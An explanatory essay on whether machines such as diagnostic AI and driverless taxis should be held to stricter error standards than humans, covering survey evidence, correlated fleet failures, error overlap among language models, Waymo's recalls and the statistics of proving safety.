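# Is it rational to hold machines to stricter error standards than humans?

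## What does it mean to hold a machine to a stricter standard?

A stricter standard is any rule or demand that requires more of a machine than of a human doing the same task. Machines now do many jobs in which a mistake can injure someone, such as reading X-rays and driving taxis. Humans make mistakes in these jobs too, so anyone deciding whether a machine may take over has to settle how many mistakes to allow it, and often the limit is fewer than the human makes. Writers on the ethics of AI call the argument over such rules the double standard debate. Mainz, Munch and Bjerring (2023) point out in *Two Reasons for Subjecting Medical AI Systems to Lower Standards than Humans* that most of this debate has been about transparency, meaning how far a machine's decisions must be explainable, and little of it about errors.

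*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a small survey at a Copenhagen radiology department that had begun using an AI program to read knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, a wearing of the joint. The team had prepared for almost a year, but the program got the first patient wrong, and they were surprised at how sceptical they became. At a morning conference in February 2022, they polled the staff on what error rate (the share of cases read wrongly) they would accept from human readers of such X-rays, and then from an AI. On average, the 44 people in the analysis accepted 11.3% from humans and 6.8% from AI.

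Earlier tests had found error rates on this task of 10–14% for human readers, measured against experts, and 13% for the program. The staff therefore tolerated about as many errors from humans as humans actually make, but the program's error rate was almost twice what they would tolerate from a machine, even though it performed about as well as a person.

There are several reasons not to rely heavily on the exact figures. Everyone answered the question about humans first. The voters included secretaries and administrators, and the poll did not record each voter's role. Opinions varied so much that the standard deviations (9.1 and 8.8 percentage points) were about as large as the averages. The team also excluded one outlier, who would have accepted 30% errors from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person shrinks the gap from 4.5 points to about 3.3. All the voters came from one department,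 which was unusually knowledgeable about AI. The team's answer to the question in their title was "not necessarily".

### Other measurements

Surveys of doctors elsewhere also found high demands, though not always higher than humans can meet. *The use and future perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (Pecqueux, Riediger and colleagues, 2022) asked German surgeons in 2021 what level of error they would accept from AI, on a scale of human experience. Of the 148 who answered, 66 wanted a screening tool to at least match a specialist with more than 15 years of practice, and 95 wanted this of a tool that makes treatment decisions. Only 29 and 43 respectively wanted the tool to be better than that specialist, so the others in each group wanted a standard that some of their colleagues already meet. *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology* (Partridge, Janda and colleagues,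 2025) found similar views among Australian dermatologists in 2024, though only 16% of those invited took part. Of those who did, 52% wanted AI to be at least as accurate as the best dermatologist before it supports a diagnosis, and 38% wanted this for melanoma screening by non-specialists.

For cars, later writers often start from the figure that self-driving vehicles must be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) arrived at this figure by surveying 499 people in China, before self-driving cars were in wide use. One group rated imagined risks from human-driven traffic and another rated imagined risks from self-driving traffic, ranging from one road death a year per 1,000 people to one per ten million. Equal shares of the two groups accepted the risk when the death rate for self-driving traffic was four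 to five times lower than the rate for human-driven traffic.

Half of the respondents also wanted the risk from self-driving cars to be about a hundredth of the current traffic risk or less. A follow-up study makes this demand look less strict. *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, repeated the survey in South Korea, found a similar ratio for deaths, and compared the Chinese answers with actual death rates. The risk that half of the Chinese respondents would accept from human drivers was about 90 times lower than the actual risk. People live with a traffic risk far above the one they call acceptable, so the comparison between the two groups better measures what they ask of machines in particular.

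The best recent measurement comes from a Swedish survey reported in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues, 2026). In 2025, questionnaires were mailed to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public. One case described a nurse who decides which patients with chest pain need emergency care. The nurse misses 16 of 100 true emergencies. The physicians would let an AI miss 5, and the public none. The nurse also refers 66 of 100 patients who do not need referral, and both groups would let the AI refer 50. Both groups therefore want fewer errors of each kind, although reducing one kind tends to increase the other. As Rasmus Arvidsson remarks in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians*, anyone can build an AI that never misses a disease by having it call everyone sick. Random sampling makes this stronger evidence than a poll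 of a conference audience, but only 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied.

In contrast, *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions* reports that patients with an eye disease, when ranking ways of deciding on further treatment, cared much less about whether a human or an AI decided than about the error rate and the presence of a second reader. They hardly minded whether that second reader was human. The way the question was asked may explain part of the difference. People who have to say how many AI errors they would tolerate give a low number, while people who compare options with several features may find that they care mostly about the errors.

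### Four forms of strictness

Most of these surveys capture only one kind of demand, a lower permitted error rate. It has a simple formula:

machine's error rate ≤ human error rate ÷ k, with k greater than 1

Suppose a clinic's doctors read 10,000 X-rays a year and misread 10% of them, or 1,000. Under an equal standard (k = 1), a machine may also misread up to 1,000. With k = 5, it may misread at most 200. A machine that misreads 400 passes the equal standard but fails the stricter one, even though it would make 600 fewer misreadings a year than the doctors.

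The survey answers translate into values of k as follows.

| Survey | Error | Human figure | Allowed to the machine | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenskjold and colleagues | Misread knee X-ray | 11.3% (tolerated) | 6.8% | 1.7 |
| Arvidsson and colleagues, physicians | Missed emergency | 16 in 100 | 5 in 100 | 3.2 |
| Arvidsson and colleagues, public | Missed emergency | 16 in 100 | 0 in 100 | no finite value |
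| Arvidsson and colleagues, both groups | Needless referral | 66 in 100 | 50 in 100 | 1.3 |
| Liu, Yang and Xu | Road death | tolerated risk | a quarter to a fifth of it | 4–5 |

So the same people, judging the same machine, can apply a k of 1.3 to one kind of error and 3.2 to another. The meaning of k also depends on which human supplies the human rate. Mainz and colleagues propose the best human who is reasonably available, since a hospital cannot have its star diagnostician on every shift. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) explains as a level well above the average driver. If careful and competent drivers crashed half as often as average ones (an invented figure), then k = 1 measured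 against them would be k = 2 measured against the average. Many people want more than that. In a December 2024 survey of 1,000 UK adults, summarised in Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, 36.8% were willing to use a vehicle exactly as safe as a competent and careful driver, and 56.5% were willing to use one that was slightly safer.

A regulator can demand more proof from a machine without changing the error rate it permits. It might ask a machine only to equal a human, but require trials and outside audits that no human has to go through. The Department for Transport's researchers held workshops with 84 people in and around Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk. When they asked afterwards which evidence of a vehicle's safety people would trust most, 35 chose independent certification or audits and 16 chose real-world safety data. Some groups said they distrusted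 information from manufacturers. Participants also expected to ask for much more proof before the vehicles were on the road than after. The sample was not representative.

Extra conditions are requirements that have nothing to do with the number of errors. Ploug et al (2021) found that the Danish public cared most that a physician stays ultimately responsible for diagnosis and treatment, then that the AI's advice is explainable, and then that someone has tested the system for discrimination. A program that made no errors could still fail all three requirements.

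A harsher response after an error is the easiest kind of strictness to overlook, because it may not appear in any written rule. A hospital that retrains a doctor after a misdiagnosis but switches off a program after a similar one treats the two unequally, even if it let both start work on the same terms. Lenskjold and colleagues suspected that a human mistake on that first morning would have caused less of a stir. One participant in the British workshops argued that since we do not ban every driver after one accident, automated cars should get some of that leniency too.

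### The parity view

One objection to a stricter standard is the parity view, which holds that harm counts the same whoever causes it, so a machine is acceptable once its expected harm is below that of the human it replaces. A patient with an overlooked tumour is equally ill whether a radiologist or a program overlooked it. Someone has to read the scan if the program doesn't, so rejecting the program means accepting the radiologist's errors. If those errors do more harm, rejecting the program causes harm that using it would have avoided. Liu, Wang and Vincent cite the policy researchers Kalra and Groves, who argued in 2017 that regulators should consider allowing self-driving cars that are only slightly safer than the average driver, because this would save more lives.

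The parity view concerns expected harm, which differs from the error rate. Expected harm is the sum of each possible outcome's harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a human makes 100 errors a year, each doing one unit of harm, for a total of 100. A machine makes only 50 such errors, but each year it also has a 1 in 100 chance of a fault that does 10,000 units of harm. Its expected harm is 50 + (0.01 × 10,000) = 150 units a year. The machine is therefore more dangerous, even though it makes half as many ordinary errors. The rare fault is a tail risk, a risk of very harmful outcomes that an average error rate may not reveal. Ten years of the machine's records would have about a 90% chance of containing no such fault.

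Given these numbers, a supporter of parity would reject the machine. The same reasoning can favour a laxer standard, with k below 1. Mainz and colleagues argue that a slightly less accurate system may be better if it detects a deadly disease earlier than any doctor can, or if it frees money for other patients. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* notes that even a modestly accurate system can be worth having if it eases workload or widens access to care.

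Two people can therefore set the same strict threshold for different reasons. One values all harm equally, which is consistent with the parity view, but thinks the facts about machines differ, perhaps because the trial was small or because there may be a hidden fault of the kind just described. For this person, k allows for what the measured error rate leaves out, and it should change as the facts become clearer. The other disagrees with the parity view and counts harm from a machine as worse in itself, say w times as bad as the same harm from a human. This person accepts the machine only when w × machine harm ≤ human harm, or equivalently, machine harm ≤ human harm ÷ w. If every error does the same harm, w = 5 gives the same threshold as k = 5.

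Researchers who record only the threshold cannot tell these two people apart. To do so, they would have to fix the facts first. If both people knew for certain that the machine would do 400 units of harm and the human 1,000, the person who was making an allowance for doubt would accept the machine. The person with w = 5 would count its harm as 2,000 and still refuse. Liu, Wang and Vincent came fairly close to this test when they told Chinese students that a self-driving taxi, or a human taxi driver, had the average safety of all human drivers. The students accepted the risk of the self-driving taxi less readily, but lower trust accounted for the difference, so they may not have believed the stated figure.

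### Three senses of "rational"

A standard can be rational in the sense that it reduces expected harm. This means judging it by its effects, including how people respond to it. In the X-ray clinic, a rule of k = 5 keeps out the program with 400 misreadings, which results in 600 extra misreadings for every year that the doctors carry on instead. Suppose the rule leads the developer to deliver, one year later, a program with 200 misreadings that nobody would otherwise have built. This program makes 200 fewer misreadings a year than the one kept out, so the clinic makes up the loss in three years. If the better program never comes, the extra misreadings keep adding up for as long as the doctors carry on.

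Rationality can also mean basing beliefs about a machine on the evidence and changing them only as much as new evidence warrants. The Copenhagen team's reaction is a fair test case. A program with a known error rate of 13% will get its first patient wrong about one time in eight, so the mistake alone was weak grounds for losing confidence. But the program failed for no reason that the team could see, and an odd failure can reveal more about a system than an ordinary one. Someone can calculate expected harm correctly and still be irrational in this sense if the probabilities they use have no basis.

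A rule can reduce total harm and still wrong somebody, so whether it can be morally justified to the people it affects is a separate question. Mainz and colleagues imagine a hospital that replaces its specialists in gastric cancer with a cheaper and slightly less accurate program, and spends the savings on better care for broken ankles. Broken ankles are far more common than gastric cancers, so total health might improve. Act utilitarians, who judge an action by its total effect on welfare, should then approve. Many other philosophers would not, because the few cancer patients could accept the hospital's calculation and still object to bearing a higher risk of an undetected cancer so that many others could recover slightly better from a fracture.

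## Is one error repeated across a fleet worse than many separate errors?

The parity view compares machines and humans by expected harm, which is an average, and two groups of drivers with the same average can fail in different patterns. Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, while cars that run the same software can all make the same mistake at around the same time. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when many units fail at once, or in the same way, because they share a component, a design or a model. If such failures do more harm than an equal number of separate ones, a machine may need a lower error rate than a human to be equally safe.

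### The same average with a different spread

If each car in a fleet of 4,000 has a 1 in 4,000 chance of breaking down on any given day, the expected number of breakdowns is 4,000 × 1/4,000 = 1 a day. This is true whether the cars break down for separate reasons or for one shared reason.

If the faults are independent, about 37% of days have no breakdowns, and most other days have one or two. The chance of ten or more in a day is about 1 in 9 million, so that would happen about once in 25,000 years. If a single shared fault causes every breakdown, all 4,000 cars stop together on one day in 4,000, or about once in 11 years, and no cars break down on the other days.

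Real fleets fall somewhere between these extremes. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how strongly one car's failure goes together with another's, from 0 for independent faults to 1 for fully shared ones. If N cars each fail with probability p, and every pair has correlation ρ, the number of failures in a day has

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The variance is the average squared distance from the expected number. The first part, Np(1 − p), is the variance for independent cars. The bracket accounts for pairs of cars failing together, since each car can be paired with N − 1 others. For the fleet above, the variance is about 1 when ρ = 0 and about 4,000 when ρ = 1. It is about 41 when ρ is only 0.01, because 4,000 cars make almost 8 million pairs.

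A correlation of 0.01 can be very hard to notice. Suppose, for example, that 1% of each car's breakdowns came from a shared fault and the rest had separate causes. The whole fleet would then stop about once in 1,100 years. An operator with ten years of records would almost certainly never have seen this happen, and might conclude that the cars fail independently.

The same bracket shows how much a second or a tenth opinion is worth. Averaging the estimates of N equally good and independent judges divides the variance of their error by N. If their errors are correlated, it divides the variance only by

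effective number of independent judges = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Ten judges with ρ = 0.7 are equivalent to 10/7.3, or about 1.4, independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

### Why the spread can matter

Harm often grows faster than the number of failures in a day. If it grew only in proportion, the two fleets would be equally harmful on average, and a supporter of parity would have no reason to prefer either. As an example of faster growth, suppose a city has 40 tow crews, and each needs an hour to remove a stalled car. With independent faults, a crew is practically always free, so stalled cars block the roads for about one car-hour a day. When all 4,000 cars stop together, the crews need 100 rounds, and the last cars wait 100 hours. The total is 202,000 car-hours. Averaged over the 4,000 days between such events, that is about 50 car-hours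 a day, or 50 times as much blockage from the same expected number of breakdowns.

The parity view is consistent with this result, since expected harm includes the harm from blocked roads. But comparing error rates is not enough to compare expected harm. Errors that occur together can also do less harm than the same errors would separately. For example, on a single narrow street, a second car stalled behind the first adds very little disruption.

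Shared errors also weaken safeguards that depend on a second check. Some hospitals have two doctors read the same scan, so that one can catch what the other misses. If each misses 10% of tumours and their misses are independent, 1% get past both. If the hospital replaces both doctors with copies of a program that misses only 5%, the copies miss the same tumours, so the pair misses 5%. The pair then overlooks five times as many tumours as the doctors did, even though each reader misses half as many. The program would pass a standard of k = 2, but it would need k = 10 to match the two doctors.

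Doctors' misses are not fully independent, because some tumours are hard for anyone to see. If their misses had a correlation of 0.2, two doctors would both miss 2.8% of tumours, which narrows the gap. A hospital could instead pair the program with one doctor. If the program's misses are independent of the doctor's, both would miss only 0.5% of tumours. Regulating who checks whom therefore achieves more here than demanding a much better program.

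A third kind of harm builds up before anyone notices the fault. Suppose a program misses one extra tumour in every 1,000 scans, and the missed tumours are discovered only after two years. A clinic that reads 10,000 scans a year will have missed 20 by then, and a hundred clinics using the program will have missed 2,000. A doctor with the same blind spot harms only their own patients. But the doctors at a hundred clinics have many different blind spots, which may do as much harm in total, and each clinic may see too few cases to find them. Pooling the clinics' records can reveal a fault they all share. The harm that builds up is therefore a good reason to monitor machines closely, but a weaker reason to demand fewer errors from them.

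The last kind of harm falls on people who get the same wrong answer everywhere. In 2021, the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan used the term algorithmic monoculture for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their mathematical model, two employers can both end up with worse hires by sharing an accurate algorithm than by using separate, less accurate judgements. An applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates gets no independent assessment from the second employer. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argued in 2022 that an arbitrary rejection by one employer need not wrong anybody, but a system that arbitrarily shuts the same person out of a large share of opportunities does.

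*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested these ideas in simulated job markets with real CVs and job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. If all 20 used the same language model, 75% would get none, since every employer would pick the same quarter. Even with 20 different models, about 20% of applicants got no interview, though some of them may have suited none of the jobs.

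The result changes when each employer can hire only one person. The number of people hired then stays the same, and applicants favoured by a shared model get many offers and can choose the job they like best. Successful applicants therefore got better matches under a single model than under any other arrangement. People who could not apply widely were also at less of a disadvantage. Sending 30 applications instead of one about doubled an applicant's chance of finding a job under a single model, but increased it about sevenfold when employers chose at random. A single model can thus benefit the average successful applicant, and the objection to monoculture rests on the people whom every employer rejects for the same bad reason.

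In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) trace one source of such rejections to shared training data. If a group makes up one in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of including none of them. Every model trained on that sample may then fail the group, however many different models there are. Reducing that chance to below 1% takes a sample of about 4,600. Separate samples protect an individual much better. If three models trained on separate data each have a 10% chance of misjudging someone, the chance that all three will is only one in 1,000.

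### Is bunching bad in itself?

All these harms are consequences of failing together. Catastrophe aversion can also be a pure preference for many small losses over rare large ones with the same expected total. Someone with this preference would think the shared fault worse even if the tow crews had unlimited capacity.

Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* opens with the fire on a mountain train in Kaprun, Austria, which killed 155 people in November 2000. Austria held two days of national mourning. Stefánsson asks whether the fire was worse than 155 deaths in a hundred road accidents spread over four months, which few people would call a catastrophe.

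Under standard decision theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A disaster is weighted by its probability like any other outcome, with no special rule for outcomes below some threshold of badness. Stefánsson reports a proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson that treating such outcomes specially violates even weaker principles of rational choice. One can still be catastrophe-averse within expected utility theory by counting each further death in an accident as worse than the one before. But this conflicts with the basis of the parity view, because the 155th victim at Kaprun then counts for more than the first. It is hard to see why that victim should count for more once we have counted the effects on rescuers, families and public life separately.

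The preference can also conflict with fairness. Suppose one of two people is certain to die and the other is safe. If we split the danger so that each has an independent 50% chance of dying, we still expect one death, but there is now a 25% chance that both die. A catastrophe-averse regulator would prefer to leave the first person certain to die. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, proved in 1980 that when risks are independent, making two people's risks more equal always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic.

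Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich show in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (2017) that the conflict can disappear when risks are linked. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, their risks are equal and they never die together. The paper also proves that, if each person's risk stays fixed, raising the correlation between two people's risks always makes the outcome more catastrophic. A shared software fault raises that correlation without making anyone's risk fairer, so Keeney's result is not a justification for it. The result does count against a general policy of avoiding large accidents above all else, because such a policy can leave more of the danger with a few people.

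Two examples in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) suggest that our intuitions follow the consequences for those who remain. The US President and Vice President fly separately so that one crash cannot kill both. But the economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1968 that a family choosing among four planes, one of them defective, should fly together. Each member's chance of survival is the same either way, but flying together almost eliminates the risk that some will have to mourn the others.

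Rheinberger and Treich found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it, though many engineers and regulators have assumed that the public is catastrophe-averse. Of the 19 results they list from studies about human lives, 13 point to a preference for the more concentrated risk, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed. In one study, 222 people compared 25–30 deaths in a single London Underground accident with the same number in separate accidents. The separate accidents seemed worse to 67% of them, and the single accident to 20%. Only 23% wanted to spend a safety budget on preventing large accidents rather than small ones.

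These studies have serious limits. All the choices were hypothetical, and most involved fewer than 1,000 deaths. Wording also had a large effect. In the best-known problem, about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 72% chose the certain outcome when the options were described as lives saved, but 78% chose the gamble when they were described as deaths. People were averse to nuclear catastrophes in one study of energy risks but showed the opposite preference for road accidents in another, so the findings may not apply to driverless cars. Some participants in the road study said they would hold the authorities accountable for many small accidents but saw a rare large one as chance. They might see a software fault in a whole fleet differently, because somebody wrote and approved the software.

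Even a strong public preference would not show that catastrophe aversion is right. For accidents of the size a taxi fleet might cause, blocked roads and lost safeguards are much better reasons for extra strictness. The distinction between the number of deaths and their wider effects matters less in extreme cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein compares a certain loss of 200 lives with a one in a million chance of losing 200 million. The expected number of deaths is the same, but he regards the second as worse because losing about two-thirds of the US population would do far more than a million times the social damage of losing 200 people.

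### How often do language models make the same mistakes?

Language models are a useful test of how much machines share errors, because models made by different companies might make different mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random picks among the wrong answers would have matched 13% and 33% of the time. Agreement was higher between models from the same company, and also between accurate models from different companies.

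Random picking is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong answers are tempting, to people as well as models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used a better one. They gave 38 models questions from ten groups of tests and had each model answer every question five times. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, then measured how much more the pair agreed than those estimates predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs whose open-ended writing had the most similar structure scored 0.167. The most different pairs scored 0.086, about half as much. Models do share errors, but much less than the raw agreement rates suggest, and choosing models carefully can reduce the overlap further.

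Spiro (2026) reports a much higher figure for forecasting in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, a study that asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which barely changed when questions whose answers were probably in the training data were removed. Spiro compares this with 0.1–0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with about 2.1 for three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2.

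This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The human figures come from other research. Also, an error here is the forecast probability minus the outcome, so an event that surprises everyone gives everyone a similar error. Two forecasters who always answered 50% would have a correlation of 1, even if neither had any particular bias. Spiro also looked for signs that models had begun to pass their errors on to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. The test detected no effect, but it had only a 23% chance of detecting one of the size it estimated. Human forecasters already tended to err on the same topics as the models before the launch (a correlation of 0.87, but across only five topics), so models may have learned some of their shared errors from people.

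Copies of one model are the clearest case of a repeated error. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet against each other on which of two answers was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% of a single copy alone, and a market of 40 copies did no better. Across four model families, the correlation fell to 0.40, and ten models with that correlation would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

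Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. In one model family, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a larger one. The questions were about common misconceptions, which may have inflated the numbers, and the team did not test any leading commercial models.

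### A blackout and closed freeway lanes

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco cut off about 130,000 customers and darkened traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Waymo said a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for an answer. On an ordinary day the same requests would hardly have delayed anyone. As with the tow crews in the example above, the harm grew quickly once requests exceeded the remote team's capacity. Human drivers also handle dark junctions badly, but they don't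 rely on a shared team to confirm that it is safe to go.

The freeway incidents followed a different pattern. US manufacturers must report safety defects they find to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix that April in which Waymo cars drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. The software had either failed to recognise the zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on a recall on 8 June.

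Twelve of these 13 events happened on two days, as one would expect when cars with the same fault meet the same roadworks. But even on the worse day, only seven cars in a fleet of thousands went wrong, because a shared fault does harm only where something triggers it. Roadworks trigger it in a few cars at a time, whereas the blackout affected a large part of a city at once.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and slowed the cars down when they might be inside one.

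The cars entered closed lanes again that autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall documents list eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped its freeway trips nationwide.

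Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from that problem and was still working on a repair. The other concerned junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had already finished the update for that problem on 6 November.

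Reports disagree about how many cars the recalls covered. The June filing lists 3,871, all with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system and capable of driverless freeway trips. Rivers gives 4,488 for each of the November recalls, which also include cars with the sixth-generation system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gives 3,871 for November, but that is the June figure, probably repeated by mistake.

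### Can one update repair the whole fleet?

A common reply to worries about shared faults is that they are also easier to fix. Nobody can quickly teach every human driver the same lesson, and each new driver has to learn it again. But Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet in two weeks. If every mistake leads to an update that prevents it everywhere, a shared fault might do less harm in the long run than thousands of separate bad habits.

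The freeway fault shows how much this depends on whether the repair works, and not only on whether every car receives it. All the cars received the June update, but a little over three months later cars were again driving into closed lanes. The update may still have helped. The published counts do not include freeway mileage, so nobody can calculate from them whether the incidents became rarer per mile. The autumn incidents may also have had a somewhat different cause.

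NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a second example, in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing. All the affected cars had updated software by the time of that filing, in December 2025. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had failed, because most of the violations had happened after Waymo said it had deployed it.

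Taking Waymo's cars off freeways worked better than repairing them, because they could then no longer enter closed freeway lanes. No authority could take thousands of careless human drivers off a road so quickly. But stopping a whole fleet causes problems when many people depend on the service. An update can also introduce a new fault into every car at once, and an attacker who finds one weakness may be able to use it on every car.

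A company can limit this danger by updating a small group of cars first. Suppose a bad update gives each car a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing per day. A 25-day trial with 40 cars has a 63% chance of revealing the fault, while a full release would cause about four failures a day from the start. A trial would probably not reveal a fault that only a citywide blackout triggers. To find that kind of fault, the company has to simulate a blackout or imagine one in advance.

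Lowering the permitted error rate is an inefficient way to reduce the harm from shared faults. In the example with the tow crews, if each car's failure rate is halved, the fleet stops every 22 years instead of every 11, but all 4,000 cars still stop together. If the operator instead divides the cars into ten groups that fail independently, the expected number of breakdowns stays at one a day, but the average blockage falls from about 50 car-hours a day to 5.5. To get the same reduction by lowering the error rate alone, the regulator would need a k of about 9. Regulating the shared fault directly makes more sense, by requiring staged updates, spare capacity for emergencies or a limit on how many cars may depend on one system. Some industries already have special limits on large accidents.

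Such requirements should not lapse just because a machine's record improves. Experience removes known faults, but as the fleet grows, the next shared fault affects more machines. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate language models had more errors in common. Using different systems can worsen results, though. In their simulated job market, employers found the best candidates when they all used recent models, even though those models shared more errors than a random selection did. It may be better for everyone to use the most accurate system when one system's mistake does little harm to the others, but a less accurate, different system can be a safer check on another's mistakes.

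## How much proof of safety is enough, and what margin does the remaining doubt justify?

A fault shared by a whole fleet can stay hidden for years if nothing triggers it. Ordinary, separate errors can also be too rare to measure, and the deadliest ones usually are. Even people who accept the parity view must decide how long a machine has to run before its record proves anything, and what to assume about its safety until then.

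### What does a clean record prove?

Suppose fatal accidents happen independently, at a constant rate of λ (lambda) per mile. The probability of having none in m miles is e^(−λm), where e is about 2.718. A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so we can rule out any rate that would produce one less than 5% of the time. The highest rate we cannot rule out is given by

e^(−λm) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/m ≈ 3/m

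If no events occur in m miles, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/m. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for anything one can count. If doctors misread 10% of a certain kind of X-ray and a program reads 30 in a row correctly, we can be 95% confident that the program is no worse than the doctors.

Road deaths are much rarer. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock started from the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To rule out a higher rate, a driverless fleet would need to drive 3/1.09 × 100 million = 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

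That record would show only that the cars are probably no worse than people. Kalra and Paddock also asked how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it caused 20% fewer deaths. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths and this fleet 2.4, which are too close to tell apart. More miles help because the gap grows in proportion to the miles, while the random variation in a count grows only with its square root. After 5 billion miles the expected numbers are 54 and 43. The fleet's count varies by about √43 ≈ 6.6, and the gap is 1.645 times that, just enough for 95% confidence. Even then the fleet has only a 50% chance of passing this test, since its count is about as likely to be above 43 as below. An 80% chance takes 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the true improvement is 5%.

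People often quote these figures without the assumed size of the improvement over human drivers. The miles needed to prove a fleet safer are roughly proportional to (1 − A)/A², where A is the fractional reduction in deaths. This ratio is 20 when A is 0.2 but only about 0.3 when A is 0.8. A fleet that caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would have a better than 80% chance of being proven safer within about 580 million miles.

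Software engineers had reached similar conclusions by 1993. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published that year, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing, and with 10,000 copies running at once the first failure would still take 114 years. Extrapolating from the rate at which testers find and fix bugs did not help. For one program, finding the last bug they would have to remove would take an average of 340,000 years.

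Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why continued testing improves software less and less. Frequent faults show up first, leaving the rare ones. In the command and control system they describe, the estimated time between failures grew 3.6-fold from the 40th failure to the 130th, while the total testing time grew almost 12-fold. They add that a repair can introduce a new fault, so engineers have to rebuild some of their confidence after every fix. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock mention neither of these papers.

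All these calculations treat time in operation as the only evidence. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) also counts what engineers believe before the road test, for example because they have verified a simple backup system that stops the car. Suppose they are 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver. Their odds are 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the driving only has to about double the odds. That takes 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of what is needed when driving is the only evidence. If they are only 10% sure, the driving has to multiply the odds by 171, which takes 476 million miles, nearly double that baseline. The method is deliberately pessimistic because it assumes that a car that misses the target is only just worse than a human driver, and therefore as hard as possible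 to tell from a safe one.

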